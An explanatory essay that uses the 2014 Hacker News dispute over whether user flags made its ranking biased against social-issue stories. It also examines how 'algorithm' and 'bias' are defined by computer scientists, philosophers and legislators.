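# Can an algorithm be biased when its results depend on what users flag?

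## User flags and the 2014 dispute over Hacker News

An algorithm is a set of rules that a computer follows to turn an input into a result. People call an algorithm biased when its results unfairly favour some groups or subjects over others. Websites that publish their users' writing use algorithms to decide which posts appear and in what order. Many also let users flag posts that seem out of place, and software lowers, hides or removes posts that collect enough flags. When users flag posts on one subject more than posts on another, those posts are lowered, hidden or removed more often, even though no programmer wrote a rule about that subject. Critics call such an algorithm biased, while defenders reply that the code treats every post alike and that the users cause the difference.

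The disagreement was unusually clear in an October 2014 dispute on Hacker News, a technology and startup discussion site owned by the American startup investor Y Combinator. Matthew Garrett, a software developer, published figures from which he concluded that the site's ranking algorithm tended to push down stories on social issues. A moderator denied it. Within a few replies, the moderator and his critics agreed that users' flags affected the ranking, but they continued to disagree.

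### What a flag does

A flag is a user's report that an item breaks the rules or does not belong on the site. Crawford and Gillespie observed in *What is a flag for?* (2014) that nearly every site that hosts its users' writing, pictures or video has some version of it. They begin with the case of a Facebook user who posted a still from the British television series EastEnders in which two men kiss. Several users flagged the picture as graphic sexual content, and Facebook took it down. Critics pointed out that kisses between men and women stayed up without comment, and Facebook eventually restored the image and apologised.

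Blocking or muting an account changes only what one user sees, while a user who flags an item is asking for action across the whole site. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (Zhang, Montague and Jhaver, 2023) describes flagging as the only way for ordinary users to ask a platform's administrators directly for such action. On large social networks, a flag usually starts a review in which human moderators or automated tools check the item against the platform's guidelines. After a user flags something, YouTube shows a thank-you message and gives no further updates, while Facebook lets users follow their reports on a dashboard.

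Still, a flag conveys very little. On Vine, a defunct short-video service, users reported a post with one click and could not give a reason. Other sites offered a menu of complaints, and The Guardian required readers to type an explanation. Crawford and Gillespie complained that even the longer menus gave users no way to mark something as troubling but worth keeping. People also flag for reasons unrelated to the rules. Zhang and colleagues cite research on online game players who flagged teammates they blamed for a defeat, and on fans of Chinese celebrities who organised mass reports against critical posts. Software that only counts flags cannot distinguish these from sincere complaints.

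On Hacker News, flags take effect without waiting for a review. Users submit links, vote for the ones they find interesting and discuss them in comments. Votes on a user's contributions add up to a score called karma, and once a user has about 30 points, a "flag" link appears next to each story. According to the moderator who posts as dang, flags reduce a story's weight in the ranking, so it tends to fall. Once a story has enough flags, the software "kills" it, which closes it to new comments and hides it from everyone except users who have chosen to see dead posts.

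Moderators can intervene after users flag a post. Eleven days after Garrett's figures reached the site, Sam Altman, then Y Combinator's president, wrote in *An Update on Hacker News* (2014) that moderators reviewed flagged stories and comments and took flagging rights away from users who flagged inappropriately. According to the Hacker News FAQ, moderators also sometimes turn off flags they consider unfair. Y Combinator later announced the opposite of a flag in *Two HN Announcements*, a "vouch" link for restoring dead posts. The link seems to have made little difference to stories. DeVault (2017), in *Analyzing HN moderation & censorship*, reported that users almost never restored a flagged story by vouching for it.

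The meaning of a Hacker News flag is less settled than its effect. Officially, a flag marks a post that breaks the guidelines or otherwise does not belong. But the site allows downvotes only on comments, and DeVault argued that many users flag stories because they have no other way to vote against them. The moderators discourage this. In July 2026, dang told users to flag posts they think break the guidelines, not posts they merely dislike, and expected the site to finally start asking flaggers for a reason. But the moderators do want flags to keep most political stories off the front page. dang wrote in December 2025 that Hacker News would become a current-affairs site without them, so moderators step in only when a flagged political story has significant new information and some chance of a decent discussion.

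### How votes, time and penalties make a ranking

The front page holds thirty stories, and their order starts from votes and age. Ken Shirriff, an engineer and blogger, had worked through the site's published code in *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009). Four years later Shirriff (2013), in *How Hacker News ranking really works*, tested whether the live site still followed it. He fetched the top 60 stories every minute for several days and compared their actual order with the order that the code predicted. The published formula turned out to be mostly accurate:

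score = (votes − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalty

A story's score rises with votes and falls with age. Because age has the larger exponent, every story eventually falls in the ranking, however popular it is. The exponent on votes is below one, so doubling the votes does not quite double the score. The last term is 1 for a story with no penalty and less than 1 for a penalized story.

If two stories are both four hours old, and one has 101 votes and the other 41, the first scores 100^0.8 / 6^1.8, or about 39.8 / 25.2 = 1.58. The second scores about 19.1 / 25.2 = 0.76. If a penalty multiplies only the first story's score by 0.4, that score falls to 0.63, and the story drops below one with fewer than half its votes. It then ranks where it would without the penalty if it had about 33 votes, or if it were about eight hours old.

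Shirriff found that, on average, about 20 per cent of the stories on the front page and 38 per cent of those on the second page had a penalty. Penalties applied to programming stories as well as news, and his list for a single day includes "Real World OCaml" and "Why You Should Never Use MongoDB". Some penalties were automatic. A title containing "NSA", the American intelligence agency whose surveillance was then in the news, apparently carried a penalty factor of 0.4, though the site later dropped this rule. Links to certain popular websites, including github.com and theguardian.com, carried penalty factors between 0.25 and 0.8.

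Another automatic rule was meant to reduce arguments. It applied to stories with at least 40 comments and more comments than votes. It multiplied a story's score by the ratio of votes to comments, squared in the published code and perhaps cubed on the live site. One story dropped from fifth place to 22nd as soon as it reached 40 comments.

Shirriff could not tell how much of the remainder came from flags, because from outside, a penalty caused by users' flags looks the same as one imposed by a moderator. Moderators can delete a story, kill it, bury it far down the list or "downweight" it by a milder amount. Of these, dang told DeVault, they frequently did only the downweighting, typically to insubstantial or sensational stories. They can also raise a story by inviting a user to resubmit it with some initial votes and protection from flags.

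Several of these can affect a single story at once. In January 2019, a blogger's essay about his parents' belief in a flat earth was at the top of the page for about an hour, then suddenly fell to 26th. As Fisher (2019) recounted in *How Hacker News stays interesting*, he wrote to the moderators and learned that one of them had penalized it, that the software for overheated discussions had then been triggered, and that users had flagged it. The story had 211 comments and 173 points. If the squared rule from the published code still applied, that ratio alone would have cut the score by about a third.

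### Garrett's figures

Garrett, like Shirriff, had to work from outside Hacker News. For his blog post *Hacker News metrics (first rough approach)*, he collected hourly snapshots of stories' ages, points and positions for just over two months. He counted a story as penalised if it ranked below an older story with fewer points and at least one of the two was on the front page.

Under the formula, more votes and less age can only raise a story's score, so if a story is newer and has more votes than another but ranks below it, something else must have lowered its score. By this test, 3,240 stories (53 per cent) had a penalty and 2,848 did not. Garrett then compared stories by keyword and concluded that "the Hacker News ranking algorithm tends to penalise stories that address social issues". He conceded that the analysis was not especially rigorous and described the evidence as consistent with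 his "innate prejudice".

On 30 October the user edwintorok (2014) posted a link to Garrett's article on Hacker News under the same title, and the thread drew 68 comments. One commenter searched the data for words that Garrett had left out. The table shows both sets of counts.

| Keyword | Penalised | Not penalised | Share penalised | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| women | 13 | 4 | 76% | Garrett |
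| female | 5 | 1 | 83% | Garrett |
| startup | 46 | 26 | 64% | Garrett |
| ARM (a chip design) | 3 | 4 | 43% | Garrett |
| woman | 2 | 7 | 22% | commenter |
| girls | 0 | 3 | 0% | commenter |
| "equal" as a word stem | 2 | 3 | 40% | commenter |
| all stories | 3,240 | 2,848 | 53% | Garrett |

Stories with the word "women" did worse than those with "woman". None of the three stories about girls had a penalty, although they covered girls' better grades, how to draw girls into engineering, and why girls learn to code easily. Two of the five penalised "female" stories had nothing to do with social issues; one was about female mice and the other about mixed-sex animals. The commenter also objected to the comparison with chip makers, arguing that even a real difference between "women" and "ARM" might reflect a dislike of everything that is not technology. Other commenters pointed to that day's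 front page, where an op-ed by Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had been in first place all day with more than 2,000 votes. One commenter described the day's top story as a diversity story.

The evidence is weak even if one accepts Garrett's choice of words. If every story had the same 53 per cent chance of a penalty, a random group of 17 would contain 13 or more penalised stories about 4 per cent of the time. That would be mildly surprising for a keyword fixed in advance, but Garrett tried several, and ten independent tests with those odds would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time. "Startup", which is not a social-justice term, gave a similarly unusual result: 46 or more penalised stories out of 72 has a probability of 4 or 5 per cent. The result for "woman" was nearly as unusual in the other direction, with a probability of about 6 per cent.

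Pooling the words weakens the case for bias further. "Women", "woman", "female" and "girls" together cover 35 stories, if no story matched two of them, and 20 of those (57 per cent) had a penalty. Without the two animal stories, the count is 18 of 33 (55 per cent), compared with 53 per cent for the site as a whole. Samples this small could hide a large effect as easily as mimic one, so the figures do not show that stories about women fared like any others, but they give little reason to think otherwise.

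The four-part test can also wrongly identify a story as penalized. Shirriff had found that, to save computation, the software recalculated a story's position only when somebody voted for it or when it was randomly picked from the top 50, which happened to one story every 30 seconds. A story that had stopped getting votes would therefore stay too high for 25 minutes on average, and any younger story with more points just beneath it would meet Garrett's conditions without having a penalty. This could happen many times in two months of hourly snapshots. The displayed points can also differ from the votes that count toward ranking, because anti-abuse software discards some votes.

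The test also misses some real penalties. If the story with 41 votes in the worked example had been ten minutes younger than the story with 101 votes, the 101-vote story would still have dropped below it, but Garrett would have had no grounds in that pair for counting the 101-vote story as penalised. In its FAQ, Hacker News answers the question of why a newer story with more points can rank lower by saying that nobody can derive rank from votes and time alone.

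The test also could not separate the effect of flags from that of software rules or moderators' decisions. In later years dang looked up what else the people who flagged a particular story had flagged, but nobody produced such records in the 2014 thread. The best support there for Garrett's general claim came from the moderator, who did not dispute that controversial social stories tended to sink and offered an explanation.

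### The exchange

The moderator's first comment was a flat denial: "The Hacker News ranking algorithm does not penalize stories that address social issues." The algorithm did not consider social issues at all, dang wrote, apart from a couple of special cases. These were meant to stop follow-up stories from clogging the front page, and the moderators switched them off once a wave of news had passed. One had weakly penalised stories about the NSA, and dang thought that a similar one still applied to ebola. The effects in Garrett's data came mostly from user flags and from the voting-ring detector, which looks for people who band together to vote a story up.

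Somebody objected that this explained the penalties without changing the overall result. dang replied that hot social and political controversies reliably attract many votes and many flags, because the community is split over them and users flag the angry fights that follow. He said the same thing happened with basic income, high-frequency trading and even a long-running quarrel among programmers over how languages should handle data types. He was willing to call the site biased, in the sense that it was biased against the poor discussions that follow when people disagree angrily. The guidelines were biased in that sense too, since they encourage some kinds of stories and discussions and not others.

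Another commenter called the denial "insanely disingenuous", arguing that flags and the ring detector were part of the site's ranking algorithm whether or not the code labelled them that way. dang replied, "Of course those are part of the ranking algorithm!" He said his point had been that, with the exceptions already mentioned, "none of the code considers social issues", and asked which part of that was disingenuous.

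The reply was evidently from Garrett, since its writer referred to "the point I was making". He wrote that if social issues were more likely than the average story to trigger the parts of the ranking system that make stories disappear, then the ranking system was biased against social issues. He considered it irrelevant that the system was also biased against various other topics. He said the people in charge of Hacker News had built a system in which stories about diversity could hardly stay visible, at a time when harassment in the industry was conspicuous enough for the mainstream press to cover it. His article had used the term "ranking algorithm", but in this reply he wrote "ranking system".

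One regular user, who guessed that he largely shared Garrett's views on diversity, admitted that he reliably flagged diversity stories when they looked likely to start a fight. "For a lot of us, this is a process issue," he said. He thought such debates could go on elsewhere on the internet but would tear Hacker News apart.

Another commenter summarised the case against dang. People flag stories that address social issues, and the ranking algorithm penalises what people flag, so it penalises stories that address social issues, even though nobody specifically intended it. Dang answered that, by that logic, the software must also be biased against whatever users downvote, since the code records those votes as well. The algorithm did penalise most stories that users flagged, but it had no information about their subjects, and if some topics drew more flags than others, that was because of "the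 inputs users give it". He thought this so obvious that he added, "I fear this dispute is purely definitional."

A commenter replied, "Does it help if we change the word 'algorithm' to 'system'?" The commenter argued that stories on certain subjects were more likely to be penalized once they entered the Hacker News system, and that people were an integral part of that system. Since the site could not exist without them, nobody could leave them out and then call the system unbiased. Another user rejected the change of wording, arguing that the algorithm was the code, the system was the whole thing, and there was nothing wrong with making it clear that the code itself did not target social issues. This branch of the thread then became sarcastic.

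A smaller, similar dispute arose at the same time over Garrett's own article, which had also lost rank on the site. dang reported that the software had detected heavy ring-voting, that no moderator had touched the post, and that its content had played no part. The detector does make mistakes. Shirriff was later told that, the year before, it had wrongly pushed his article on penalties off the front page. A user asked whether certain types of content set the detector off more often than others. dang agreed that people posting their own startups did, as did friends voting for friends' blog posts, but added, "But is that a bias of the algorithm? That strikes me as a stretch."

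## What the word "algorithm" covers

By the end of the Hacker News thread, one commenter counted the site's users as part of what ranked the stories, while another wanted "algorithm" to mean only the code. Researchers and legislators use the word in both senses, and in a third that falls between them.

In the narrow sense, an algorithm is only a set of rules, which could be written on paper and never run on a computer. In the middle sense, it is a running program together with its settings and the data it has stored or learned. In the broad sense, it is the whole system, including the people who use and run it.

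On Hacker News, the narrow sense covers the ranking formula and the rules for applying penalties. The middle sense adds the number of flags needed to kill a story, the penalty factor for each website, and the current votes and flags in the database. The broad sense also includes the users who vote and flag, the moderators, and the guidelines that both groups should follow.

### Who uses which sense

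Computer scientists usually use "algorithm" in the narrow sense. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, quotes the definition of the engineering body IEEE, "a finite set of well-defined rules" for solving a problem in a limited number of steps. Hill, in *What an Algorithm Is* (2016), wanted a definition that matched how computer scientists name, teach and exchange algorithms, and settled on a "finite, abstract, effective, compound control structure, imperatively given" that accomplishes a purpose under stated conditions. Finite means that the description has an end. Abstract means that the algorithm does not exist in space or time, so two machines can run the same one. Effective means that whoever follows it needs no judgement or insight. A compound control structure is a set of organised steps that change one state of affairs into another, and "imperatively given" means that the steps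 are instructions rather than a description of the result.

Suppose a person has to put index cards in numerical order. They could slot each new card into its place in the sorted stack, or spread all the cards on a table and keep picking up the lowest one left. Hill counts these as two algorithms for one task. Both produce the same result, and programmers choose between such methods based on speed or memory use.

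Gillespie (2014), in *Algorithm [draft] [#digitalkeywords]*, pointed out that engineers' narrow meaning of "algorithm", the series of steps that carries out a model, leaves little for anyone interested in the social effects of algorithms. The choices that matter to them are usually made earlier, when designers create the model by deciding what problem to solve, turning the goal into something a computer can measure and assigning weights. By that definition, even Hacker News's decision to let flags lower a story belongs to the model.

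Outside engineering, people rarely separate the rules from the program that runs them. *The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) follows what it calls the folk convention, using "algorithm" to mean both a set of instructions and its implementation in a physical system. Gillespie observed in *The Relevance of Algorithms* that users also treat an algorithm and its database as one working thing. Dourish, in *Algorithms and their others*, starts from a narrower use, in which the algorithm is only one part of a program. It comes from the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth's 1975 formula: algorithms plus data structures equal programs.

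The difference between rules and settings can affect whether an algorithm counts as biased. Hacker News once lowered stories with "NSA" in the title. Suppose its programmers had written a general rule, "multiply a story's score by the factor listed for any word in its title", and kept the list of words in a separate file. The rule would not mention any subject, so someone using the narrow sense of "algorithm" could claim that it was not biased against stories about the NSA, but few people would accept that. dang, who generally used the word for the code, listed the NSA penalty as an exception to his claim that the code ignored social issues. He did not say how the programmers had stored it.

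Social researchers often use the word more broadly still. Gillespie described it as the name of one part that has come to stand for the whole, including the model, its goal, the data, the software, the hardware, and people at every stage. Even designers of algorithms slip into this usage. *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?* (Seaver, 2018) calls algorithms "complex sociotechnical systems" and gives the example of an engineer who built automatic radio stations for a music recommendation company. The engineer adjusted the weights of features such as popularity and tempo, listened to the result, and passed it to teammates, then to the whole company, then to small groups of users. If those users listened less, the product manager could undo the change. Seaver advises people to "look for a bigger loop" when they see no person in an automated process.

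Legislators have used the word inconsistently. Stinson noticed that the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2019, had algorithms in its title but automated decision systems in its text. The Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* does the same. It defines an automated decision system as any "system, software, or process" that uses computation and whose result serves as a basis for a decision, which is close to the middle sense. The bill also covers any "augmented critical decision process", meaning a procedure or other activity that uses such a system to make a decision with serious effects on a consumer's life. That would include the work of staff who act on the software's output.

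A House bill of the same title would instead require assessments of "certain algorithms". Washington State's *Substitute House Bill 1655* used the narrow sense, defining an algorithm as a computerized set of steps for a task, and had a separate term for systems that make or support government decisions. Lawmakers choose their terms to fit the conduct they want to regulate, so none of these definitions can settle an argument about a discussion site.

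Gillespie saw both advantages and drawbacks in the broad sense of "algorithm". It lets a journalist question an algorithm's effects without having to distinguish a model from its training data. But it makes many tools look like one and hides the people involved, which helps companies that want to blame "the algorithm" for their own choices.

### Stinson's rules for a task

Stinson thinks the extreme senses make the question of whether algorithms can be biased too easy. If an algorithm is only mathematics and logic, calling one biased makes no more sense than calling 2 + 2 = 4 biased. Bridewell and colleagues quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote in 2020 that machine-learning algorithms cannot be racist or sexist any more than the formula y = ax + b can. If an algorithm is a computer system at work in society, it just as obviously can be biased. Stinson therefore uses the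 word for something intermediate, a set of rules for a specific problem or task. She thinks the IEEE definition supports this use, since it refers to rules for solving a problem.

Stinson's example is alphabetical order. Nobody loses much when a conference uses it to divide people among registration desks. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area used it to assign children to online classes, but they had not hired enough teachers, and children whose surnames began with Z waited an extra two weeks for lessons. Most of those children were Chinese-Canadian. Stinson once supervised a university exam where the students whose surnames began with Z, nearly all of them Asian, sat together in one hall. They lost nothing, because the hall had the same light, paper and desks as the others. The rule was much the same in each case, and the harm came from how the school boards used it.

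This intermediate sense differs from the middle sense because the Toronto rule needs no running program and no stored or learned data. A clerk could apply it to a paper list. The intermediate sense is the narrow sense with the task included in the definition. Hill similarly added a purpose to a definition that had left it out, partly because the instructions for a simple cipher (shift every letter by 13 places) do not show that they are for disguising text. But Hill's purposes are narrower than Stinson's task. For Hill, a sorting algorithm is for producing a sorted list, whether a registration desk or a school board uses it, whereas Stinson's task includes what people do with the list.

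That makes her sense hard to apply to Hacker News, because the two sides disagreed about the ranking's task, and reading the code would not show which side was right. A rule that lowers flagged stories works well if the ranking is meant to keep angry quarrels off the front page. It may work poorly if the front page is meant to keep people in the technology industry informed about their field, which is closer to Garrett's view.

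Stinson makes one exception to her own usage, applying the phrase "algorithmic bias" to bias anywhere in a computational system. In her terms, a site could therefore show algorithmic bias even if its algorithm were unbiased.

### Steps that people carry out

Computer scientists use the term "human computation" for procedures in which people carry out some of the steps. To label photographs, for example, a program can show each one to two strangers, ask both to type words for what they see, and save any word that both have typed. The procedure specifies when to ask and what to do with the answers, but only the people identify what is in the photograph.

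Only part of this would count as an algorithm under Hill's definition. A person who sorts index cards by hand is carrying out an algorithm, so people can perform the steps, but the steps can't require judgement. Hill rejects the common comparison of algorithms with recipes because cooks have to use judgement, and says that a set of instructions is not an algorithm if someone can follow it well or badly. People can name the contents of a photograph well or badly, so a purely mechanical definition covers sending out the photographs and comparing the answers, but excludes the main step, naming the contents.

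One way to keep the definition is to treat the people as an oracle. In the theory of computation, an oracle is a device that answers a question in a single step, by a method the procedure doesn't specify. The rules around the oracle are then fully mechanical, but nobody could predict a photograph's label from them alone.

Flagging resembles this up to a point. Hacker News's software cannot tell whether a story belongs on the site, and the moderators ask users to flag the ones that do not. But the labelling program cannot continue without an answer, while the ranking code will order the front page whether or not anybody flags. Unlike the strangers labelling photographs, flaggers are not assigned anything to assess. They volunteer a flag when they happen to see a story and object to it.

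Moderators can also adjust rankings by hand. The flat-earth essay of 2019 fell in the rankings partly because a moderator had penalised it. In the narrow sense, neither the moderator's decision nor the users' flags were part of the algorithm. In the middle sense, the algorithm includes the penalty once it is in the database, but not the decision to impose it.

Gillespie thought it important to distinguish what software does from what staff do by hand, and gave the example of deleting obscene images, which platforms do both ways. Seaver's account of a failure at Google weighs against separating the two. In 2015 Google Photos labelled a picture of Jacky Alciné, a Black programmer, and a friend as gorillas. The label was gone by the next day, and it later emerged that engineers had blocked the software from labelling most nonhuman primates. Seaver argued that this fix, though crude, changed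 how "the algorithm" works. That seems right even in the middle sense, since the block is a setting that affects every later photograph. A moderator's decision to penalize one essay doesn't affect the next story, so it is part of the algorithm only in the broad sense.

### Input, step or component

dang called users' flags inputs, and his critics called the users part of the system. One could also call flagging a step in the procedure.

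An input is something that a procedure receives but does not produce. If flags are inputs, one can test the algorithm for a penalty on some subject by checking whether two stories with the same votes, age and flags but different subjects get the same score. Dang's account implies that they would, apart from special cases like the one for the NSA. Unequal flagging then comes from outside the algorithm, and the programmers' part in it is deciding to accept flags and how much weight to give them. Inputs can still be inspected, and the 2025 Senate bill would require companies to document, as far as possible, where a covered system's input data came from and how representative they were.

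A step is an operation that the procedure calls for. User flagging does not fit this definition easily, because nobody has to flag anything, and an operation that may or may not happen, at any time, is hard to include in a set of well-defined rules. If flagging did count as a step, Hacker News's procedure would be to publish a story, have users flag it if it does not belong, lower it according to the flags, and let a moderator check the result. A user who flagged a story out of mere dislike would then be carrying out the procedure wrongly, like a clerk who misfiles a card, and a moderator who switched off unfair flags would be correcting the mistake.

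A component is a lasting part of a larger whole. If the users are a component, the test becomes whether a story's score changes when we alter only its subject and keep the same users and code. Let r be the rule that turns votes v, age a and flags f into a score, and let u be the users' behaviour, which turns a story s into flags. (Votes depend on the story too, but holding them fixed keeps the comparison simple.) If we treat flags as inputs, we examine r(v, a, f), in which the subject does not appear. If we treat users as a component, we examine r(v, a, u(s)), in which the subject can affect the score because users read the story, or at least its title, before they flag it.

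Both expressions describe the same site. Users' flags are an input to the code, just as the voting-ring detector's output is an input to the ranking formula, and dang readily agreed that the detector was part of the ranking algorithm. So the fact that flags are an input doesn't by itself put the flaggers outside the algorithm. Anyone who counts the detector but not the users needs another reason. One possible reason is that the site's programmers wrote the detector and can change it at will, whereas they can only influence what users flag.

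### Procedures that keep taking input

In the textbook description, an algorithm takes its input, works through its steps and stops. Most modern programs are interactive, meaning that input and output alternate. In an example from University of Toronto course notes, a user types an amount in Canadian dollars, gets the equivalent in US dollars, and then types another amount.

In *Why Interaction Is More Powerful Than Algorithms* (1997), the computer scientist Peter Wegner used this difference to argue that interactive systems can do things no algorithm can, because they keep receiving input while they run, and later inputs can depend on their earlier outputs and on events in the outside world. Other computer scientists disputed whether this amounts to greater computing power, but his description of interactive systems fits Hacker News.

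The currency converter's first result doesn't affect its second. On Hacker News, a story's position at noon affects how many people see it in the next hour, and so how many can vote for it or flag it. Those votes and flags then change its position. *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle* (2016) adapts mathematics from the study of cultural evolution to model cycles of this kind, in which recommendations and people's choices keep affecting each other.

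The critics have a point here, because dang's phrase "the inputs users give it" suggests that users' opinions exist before the software runs, whereas the ranking partly determines who has the chance to flag. But the terminology supports dang. Wegner kept "algorithm" for the closed procedure and used another word for the open-ended one. Hill, too, would not call a shop's checkout system or a flight simulator an algorithm, because such things run continuously and are too complex, though they contain programs that carry out many algorithms. By the same reasoning, Hacker News as a continuously running system is not an algorithm, but each recalculation of a story's score is the work of one, since it takes the votes, age and penalties as they stand and ends with a number.

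### "The algorithm penalises these stories"

Suppose someone claims that the algorithm is biased against stories on sexism in the technology industry. In the narrow sense of "algorithm", this is true only if some rule singles those stories out, as the special case for the NSA did with stories about the NSA. One would check the claim by reading the rules. A rule that lowers flagged stories does not single out stories on sexism, although it will lower any of them that collect enough flags.

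In the middle sense, the claim is about what the program has done with the data in it. To check it, one would use the program's records to compare how often it lowered stories on sexism with how often it lowered others. Garrett tried to do roughly this from outside. The claim could be true one month and false the next, with no change to the code, because users had flagged differently.

In the broad sense, the claim is that the site as a whole tends to push such stories down, by whatever combination of flags, code and moderators' decisions. This could be true even if moderators arranged every story by hand. A programmer who takes the word narrowly will hear an accusation about the code. They may search the code, find no rule about sexism and deny the charge, but that doesn't address a claim about the whole site.

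## What "bias" means and what it is measured against

People who agree on what counts as the algorithm can still disagree about what would make it biased. In the Hacker News thread, dang rejected an accusation of bias on social issues but defended a policy of discouraging angry discussions, which he also called a bias.

Some researchers use "bias" to mean any systematic departure from a standard, which is the norm or true value they compare a result with. Others use the word only for departures that are unfair or otherwise wrong.

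### Unfair discrimination and its sources

Under Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's influential definition in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), a computer system is biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. As Stinson quotes them, a system discriminates unfairly if it denies someone "an opportunity or a good", or gives them an undesirable outcome, on "grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate".

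By this definition, a system is biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly. A random fault that wipes out one person's loan application is unfair to that person, but it isn't bias because it isn't systematic. Software that turns down everyone who has failed to repay earlier loans isn't biased either, since that is a reasonable ground for systematic refusal.

This definition requires unfairness, but not intention or a biased person. Stinson reads it as defining bias by outcomes. The Toronto school boards meet the definition even if nobody there had anything against children whose surnames began with Z.

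Still, because the definition refers to grounds, a bad outcome is not quite enough to show bias. A story may sink on Hacker News because it collected many flags, which sounds like a reasonable ground. But some users may have flagged it simply because they dislike the author's opinion, which may be a worse one. A critic and a defender of the algorithm could therefore accept the same definition and still disagree about whether the algorithm is biased, because they are looking at different grounds.

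The definition also concerns people, whereas Garrett complained about how topics were treated. To use it, he would have to name who lost out, perhaps the writers whose stories sank or women in the industry whose complaints reached fewer readers. This requirement weakens dang's reply that quarrels over programming languages sink in the same way, because it is much harder to name anyone wronged when an argument about data types disappears.

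Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted biases by source. Preexisting bias exists independently of the system, and usually before it, in society or in the people who design the system. Technical bias comes from the technology and from how designers use it. This category, which Stinson calls "a hodge-podge", includes screens too small to show every option, misused random number generators, and crude formal versions of complicated concepts. Emergent bias arises when people use the system, typically some time after its designers have finished. For example, a system with written instructions works badly for people who can't read.

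Stinson tests these categories on Street Bump, an app that Boston released in 2011. Drivers left their phones in the car, and the app reported jolts to the city so that it could find and fix potholes, according to CRN's *MIT Professor*. Kate Crawford objected that the app collected data only where many people had smartphones. Gent, in *Beware of the gaps in Big Data*, reported that it found a disproportionate number of potholes in wealthier neighbourhoods because its users were younger and richer than Boston residents overall.

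This case could fit each category. The bias could be preexisting, because smartphone ownership was already unequal before the app came out. It could be technical, because the app needs hardware that only some phones have. Or it could be emergent, because the designers expected users to have resources that many residents lacked. Stinson concludes that "it is hard to say" which one applies.

The three categories describe different contributions to a single result. Street Bump's map of Boston would have been less lopsided if residents had been equally likely to own phones, if the city had put sensors in its own vehicles, or if the designers had foreseen the gap and adjusted the counts. Looking for the source of the bias wrongly assumes that there is only one. Stinson prefers to ask where in a system a bias arises and, separately, who is responsible for it. Street Bump's bias would then lie in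 data collection, and she considers the people behind the app to have discriminated by accident.

A site that relies on flags has the same mixture. Users arrive with opinions about which subjects cause trouble. Hacker News's rule for overheated discussions treats a high ratio of comments to votes as a sign of anger, which reduces a complicated concept to a crude formula. If DeVault was right that people flag stories because they cannot downvote them, they are using the flag for a purpose its designers did not intend.

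### Departures from any standard

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) do not require bias to be unfair. They write that bias "simply refers to deviation from a standard", and that there are as many types of bias as types of standard. A statistical bias deviates from a statistical standard (such as the true value in a population), a moral bias from a moral norm, and a legal bias from a legal norm. None of these requires a biased person or a bad intention.

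In statistics, an estimate's bias is its average over many samples minus the true value. Danks and London point out that people sometimes choose a biased estimate on purpose because it varies less from sample to sample. Suppose a site is estimating what share of readers would flag a new story, and only two people have read it. If the true share is 10 per cent, the share among two readers is right on average, but it can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, and its typical error is about 21 percentage points. The site could instead calculate the share as if 20 more people had read the story and one of them had flagged it. This estimate is biased, because it averages about 5.5 per cent, but its typical error is only about 5 points.

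The same facts can be biased by one standard and not by another. Danks and London cite American figures in which women made up 7.8 per cent of aerospace engineers and 97 per cent of speech and language pathologists. Both professions show a statistical bias because their makeup differs from that of the population. Whether either shows a moral bias depends on what the shares ought to be and on why they differ. Without an argument on those points, a difference in outcomes between groups or subjects is only a disparity. Garrett's percentages would have shown only a disparity even if they had been reliable.

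An algorithm sometimes departs from one standard in order to meet another. Danks and London imagine an autonomous weapon with a module that stops it from firing at apparent enemies near a protected historical site. The module is meant to make the weapon's decisions systematically different from what they would be without it. They conclude that the "bare accusation" that an algorithm is biased is uninformative. An accuser also has to say which standard the algorithm departs from, by how much, and why the departure is objectionable.

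This definition is useful because it makes people state their standard. But any ranking counts as biased under it, since any ranking departs from some standard, if only alphabetical order. Someone who shows that Hacker News is biased in this sense has shown almost nothing until they defend their choice of standard.

### Kelly's norms and Johnson's assumptions

In *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly describes bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness, so not every standard counts. A referee who tends to favour one team departs from a norm of impartiality. One who confuses two kinds of foul at random is incompetent but not biased, because the mistakes have no pattern. Kelly also allows a sense of the word that carries no criticism, as when a coin is called biased because it lands heads more often than a fair coin would.

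So on Kelly's account, bias doesn't require intention or a biased person. It doesn't always require unfairness, since the broken norm may concern evidence rather than justice. For example, someone who believes only what suits them is biased even if they harm nobody.

A review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a referee might misjudge one kind of foul in the same way every time, for both teams. Such a referee systematically departs from the rules of basketball but favours nobody, and does not seem biased. Kelly accepts that there are awkward cases like this, such as someone who always mispronounces the same word. He answers that he is offering a more precise version of the concept, which may differ from ordinary usage in marginal cases.

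The referee's case seems to lack a feature that Kelly sees in many typical biases, a failure to treat like cases alike. On Hacker News, code that lowers every heated discussion, whether it is about sexism or data types, treats like cases alike if the relevant likeness is heat, but treats them differently if it is how much a story matters to people in the industry. We can't use the principle of treating like cases alike to decide which likeness is relevant.

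Kelly also separates biased processes from biased outcomes. Public Discourse (2023) illustrates this with a sample that was drawn from a single city but happens to match the whole American population. The process is biased even though the outcome is not. Conversely, a random process can produce a misleading result. Garrett had tried to measure outcomes, and dang replied by describing part of the process, so their claims did not directly contradict each other.

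Kelly's account can also explain why accusations of bias so often come from both sides. People tend to treat their own norms as correct, so they find few departures in themselves and many in their opponents. In edwintorok's thread, dang described a similar pattern, in which many people on heated issues conclude that Hacker News's community, software and moderators are all biased against their side. He took this as a sign that the community was divided. That is plausible, but complaints from both sides do not prove that a site is even-handed, because a site could lean heavily one way and still annoy people on the side it favours.

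*Varieties of Bias* (Johnson 2024) defends a definition of bias as whatever settles a question that the evidence leaves open, by systematically favoring some answers over others. The definition does not refer to any norm. Johnson's simplest example is a shaded circle on a flat page. The light reaching the eye fits a bump, a hollow or a flat disc equally well, but most people see a bump or a hollow, depending on the shading, because human vision relies on the assumption that light comes from above. The assumption is usually right, since most light comes from the sun. Without some assumptions, neither people nor learning programs could draw conclusions beyond what they had observed.

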